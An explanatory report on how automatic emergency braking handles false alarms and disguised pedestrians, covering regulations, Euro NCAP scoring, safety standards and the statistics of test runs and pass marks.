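A car that brakes hard when nothing is in its way can cause a crash behind it. Suppose a driver is following 15 metres behind at 50 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver travels 21 metres before braking, so if the car in front stops completely and both cars brake equally hard, the cars will collide.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars that braked unexpectedly while a driver-assistance function controlled their speed. Complaints had risen from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports by the time it closed the case in June 2026. Officials investigating Honda's automatic emergency braking reviewed 475 reports of braking for no apparent reason, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking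 System Problem*. Three of those reports described a crash, two of them with alleged injuries. Calculating a rate from these counts would require the distance driven and the number of drivers who never complained.

Very small error rates are enough to cause the problem. Suppose an obstacle detector is wrong in one frame in 1,000. At 30 frames a second, it processes 108,000 frames an hour and is wrong in 108 of them. A designer can require several detections in a row before the car brakes, which removes almost all false alarms if the errors are independent. But a shadow or a cloud of steam that fools the detector once will probably fool it again in the next frame. The last column assumes a 90% chance of that:

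| Detections in a row before braking | Extra distance travelled at 50 km/h | Needless stops per hour, independent errors | Needless stops per hour, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 108 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 m | 0.0001 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 2.3 m | Almost none | 6.4 |
| 15 | 6.5 m | Almost none | 2.5 |
| 30 | 13.4 m | Almost none | 0.5 |

Even if it waits a second before braking, the car with clustered errors stops needlessly once every two hours. It could brake on a single frame and make only one needless stop in 1,000 hours only if its detector were wrong in no more than about one frame in 11 million.

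This is why designers suppress weak detections, by raising the threshold, waiting for more frames or requiring confirmation from a second sensor. All three measures make the system more likely to miss a disguised pedestrian, whose weak, intermittent detections look much like false alarms. Uber's one-second delay is an extreme case. The car covered about 19 metres in that second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator.

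Label-free checks make the choice harder because many harmless things are solid or seem to be. Plastic bags, steam and low branches can fill cells in an occupancy map. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't blocking its path, and both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower when harmless objects were nearby.

A graded response makes mistakes less harmful. Suppose a car at 50 km/h slows gently, at 2 m/s², while it spends one second checking a weak detection, and then brakes at 7 m/s² if the object is real. It stops in 23 metres, instead of the 28 it would need if it kept its speed during the check. If the detection was false, the car has lost only 7 km/h and the driver behind has barely had to react. The car should reserve hard braking for objects that several frames or a second sensor confirm, and for those so close that gentle braking would be too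 late.

A tester can measure false alarms safely by running the check on ordinary roads with its brake command disconnected and logging each time it would have braked. If there are no false commands in 300 hours of varied driving, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. The car must then stop for the stroller, the workwear and the patterned jacket on the track with the same settings. Otherwise, a supplier could make either result look good by adjusting the threshold between the two tests.

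## Setting the pass mark: what official tests require and leave out

None of the main official tests in Europe and the United States drives a car towards a dummy in reflective workwear, a person pushing a stroller or someone wearing a computed pattern. A car can therefore pass them all and still miss disguised pedestrians. Manufacturers and testers have to set their own pass marks for disguises and do enough test runs to support them.

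### Legal requirements in Europe and the United States

Since July 2026, all newly registered cars in the EU must have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians, dpa-AFX reports. *UN Regulation No. 152* sets the technical requirements for cars and vans. It comes from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules. Later amendments, phased in from May 2024, made the pedestrian test stricter, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020).

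In the test, a standard dummy crosses the car's path at right angles, in daylight and in full view. It always wears the same clothes and carries nothing, and the test includes no attempt to deceive the car. The lack of a night test matters most for reflective clothing. In September 2025, Germany suggested that the UN work on pedestrian braking at night, and several delegations reacted positively, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025).

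NHTSA issued the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024, but it does not bind manufacturers yet. It requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to brake for them at up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). It also includes a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction, a scenario that *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected. The rule's tests do not vary the pedestrian's clothing or carried objects.

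The deadline for large manufacturers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, citing tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although some trade reports, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, describe the delay as decided.

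According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the car industry also sued in 2025 to block the rule, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology, and the case is still pending. The industry's main published complaint is about stopping for vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph, not about pedestrians.

### What Euro NCAP adds

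Euro NCAP is a voluntary safety rating that covers much more than the law requires. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes adults who walk or run across the road, adults who walk along it and a child who emerges from behind parked cars. The car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h in most of these scenarios, by day and at night. The manufacturer predicts the result for each combination of speed and impact point, and a laboratory checks a random selection.

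The 2026 protocol also gives points for "robustness", meaning that the car still performs well when conditions change slightly. Laboratories test some of these changes on the track, such as a faster pedestrian. Another category, "appearance", covers colour, accessories and shape, which could include workwear or a school bag. It has no track test, and the manufacturer submits its own evidence instead.

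Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) sets out what that evidence should contain. The manufacturer describes how it tested the system and supplies at least three clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, in which the system classifies the person correctly. Euro NCAP prescribes no detection rate, and manufacturers can withhold figures that they consider commercially sensitive. Three clips of people in safety vests might meet the requirement, even though the cars in ADAC's test recognised a vest but mostly failed with workwear.

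Few points depend on it anyway. The pedestrian scenarios are worth 10 points, of which 1 is for robustness. The protocol divides that point among the scenarios, then divides each scenario's share equally among the 7 to 10 categories that apply. Appearance is worth:

0.25 ÷ 7 + 0.25 ÷ 9 + 0.5 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.11 points

A manufacturer that submits nothing on clothing therefore loses about 1% of the pedestrian score.

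According to the German car site ecomento, ADAC states that neither the law nor test protocols such as Euro NCAP's require cars to recognise reflective clothing. This is correct for the law and for Euro NCAP's track tests. But Euro NCAP's rating gives a little credit for evidence about appearance, so the protocol partly covers clothing.

Euro NCAP had considered going further. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe early research with four cars in which the dummy wore a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress. They explain that some of the variations they tested were left out of the protocol because of concerns about feasibility, repeatability and relevance. Repeatability is difficult because reflective strips get dirty and their brightness depends on the headlights, but track tests by IIHS, AAA and ADAC show that a laboratory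 can run such a test.

Partial hiding gets more attention. Besides the child behind parked cars, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes scenes with a rubbish bin, a lamp post, bollards, parked bicycles or a second pedestrian next to the walking route. Euro NCAP can order track tests of these scenes but does not run them routinely. The object always stays still while the dummy walks past, so these scenes can't represent a stroller, which moves with the person pushing it.

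### UN rules on automated driving and cybersecurity

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves in their lane on roads closed to pedestrians. The car must still avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it, but the regulation does not require tests that vary what that person wears or carries. Broader UN work on automated driving relies more on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. The safety case covers strollers and workwear only if the manufacturer or an assessor identifies them as a risk.

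UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. Manufacturers must assess the threats to each type of vehicle and test their countermeasures. The regulation contains no pedestrian test, and its examples of threats are mostly digital, such as false messages and altered software updates. However, manufacturers must also assess relevant risks beyond these examples.

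| Rule or rating | Status in December 2026 | Clothing | Carried or pushed objects | Partial hiding | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152 | Mandatory in the EU | No | No | No | No |
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Due in 2029, delay to 2031 proposed | No | No | One scenario | No |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary | Manufacturer's evidence only | Manufacturer's evidence only | Track tests | No |
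| UN Regulation No. 157 | Mandatory for cars with this function | No | No | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Mandatory in the EU | No | No | No | Risk assessment, but no set test |

### One missed detection, two duties

Safety standards divide failures by their cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation that no attacker caused. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including the choice and checking of training data, and applies alongside the others. These standards are not laws, but manufacturers use them to show they took reasonable care.

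Suppose a detector misses a road worker for 40 frames because of a reflective jacket. The next day, it misses someone else for 40 frames because of a computed pattern. The car reacts identically, but the manufacturer's duties differ:

| | Reflective jacket | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| What the manufacturer must estimate | How often cars meet such jackets, and how often they fail to brake | How much time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack takes, and how much harm it could do |
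| Suitable test | Many runs with ordinary jackets | The strongest attack that testers can devise, including adaptive attacks |
| Under ISO/PAS 8800 | Check that the training data include workwear | Check how easily patterns fool the detector |
| After the car goes on sale | Look for missed workers in road data | Watch for new patterns and methods |

The division leaves a gap if the safety team treats patterned clothing as an attack while the security team, which mostly deals with hacking, treats it as a camera problem. The duty to consider unlisted risks is broad enough to include such clothing, because someone has chosen an input that disables a safety function. That remains true even if a manufacturer argues that the pattern is not a cyberattack because nobody has touched the car's electronics and the camera has recorded the shirt correctly.

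The wearer's intention can also change which duty applies. If thousands of people buy a patterned jacket to avoid surveillance cameras, it will be ordinary clothing on the roads where the carmaker's vehicles drive, so it also belongs under ISO 21448. One team should keep a single list of disguises and assign each to at least one standard.

### What 30 runs without a collision prove

Suppose a car avoids a dummy in workwear in all 30 runs. Its true collision rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 runs without a collision is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

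(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n runs without a collision, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, which gives 10% for 30 runs. The shortcut is too high for very small samples, so the table uses the exact calculation:

| Runs | Upper limit after no collisions | Upper limit after one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
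| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits apply only to the conditions tested. Thirty runs on one night with one jacket are weak evidence about other nights and jackets, because a problem with that jacket would affect every run. Six runs on each of five nights, with a different jacket each time, are better evidence.

Repeating failed runs weakens a test. In Euro NCAP's checks without a robustness variation, a car that misses its predicted result can have two more runs, and passes if both succeed. A car that fails 20% of the time would pass such a check with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8² = 93%, and would pass all three standard checks in a scenario 80% of the time. Allowing reruns may be reasonable for confirming a manufacturer's predictions across many scenarios, but a pass can't show that failures are rare.

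### Choosing an acceptable rate

The acceptable collision rate depends on how often the car is the pedestrian's only protection. Suppose that, across a fleet of 100,000 cars with AEB, drivers fail to notice a road worker 100 times a year. If AEB fails 10% of the time, the cars hit ten workers a year, compared with one if it fails 1% of the time. It takes about 30 test runs without a collision to support a failure rate no higher than 10%, and about 300 to support one no higher than 1%.

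A driverless fleet needs a far lower failure rate. If 1,000 robotaxis each have to brake for a road worker once a week, that is 52,000 times a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean 520 failures. Showing that the fleet would fail less than once a year would take about 156,000 runs without a collision. No test track can provide that many, so the company also needs recorded approaches, simulation checked against track runs, and a second sensor that can trigger the brakes.

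A strict pass mark can also reject good cars. A car with a true collision rate of 2% has only a 56% chance of completing 29 runs without a collision, the minimum needed to rule out a rate of 10%. Allowing one collision in 46 runs gives pedestrians the same protection and raises the car's chance of passing to 77%. The tester must choose between these plans before the first run, because adding 17 runs only after a collision makes an unsafe car more likely to pass.

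Even a car that stops well short of the dummy needs enough test runs, because it may occasionally fail to react at all, as the Accord did in AAA's tests.

To defend the result, a tester should write down the following before testing starts:

- the disguises, speeds, light levels and control clothing
- what counts as a failure, such as any contact or an impact above a stated speed
- the number of runs and the number of failures allowed
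- the reasons for discarding a run, such as a dummy that strayed from its path
- the limit on needless braking with the same software and settings

Euro NCAP also guards against needless braking. If a car cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h, the manufacturer must show that false alarms are rare in normal driving.

### A pass mark for deliberate attacks

A collision rate averaged over many patterns is a poor pass mark for deliberate deception. If nine patterns never work and the tenth works every time, the average is 10%, but an attacker will use the tenth. The pass mark should apply to the most effective pattern found, and the test report should state how much time, access and expertise the testers had.

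Small samples make it hard to identify that pattern. Suppose ten patterns each cause a collision in 10% of runs, and the tester tries each one five times. There is a 57% chance that at least one will cause two or more collisions and look much more dangerous than the rest. The tester should repeat the most effective patterns in new runs and base the result on those runs alone.

Even 300 new runs without a collision would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the patterns tested, not for patterns designed later. The manufacturer should therefore set a date for the next attack test and bring it forward if a stronger attack method appears.
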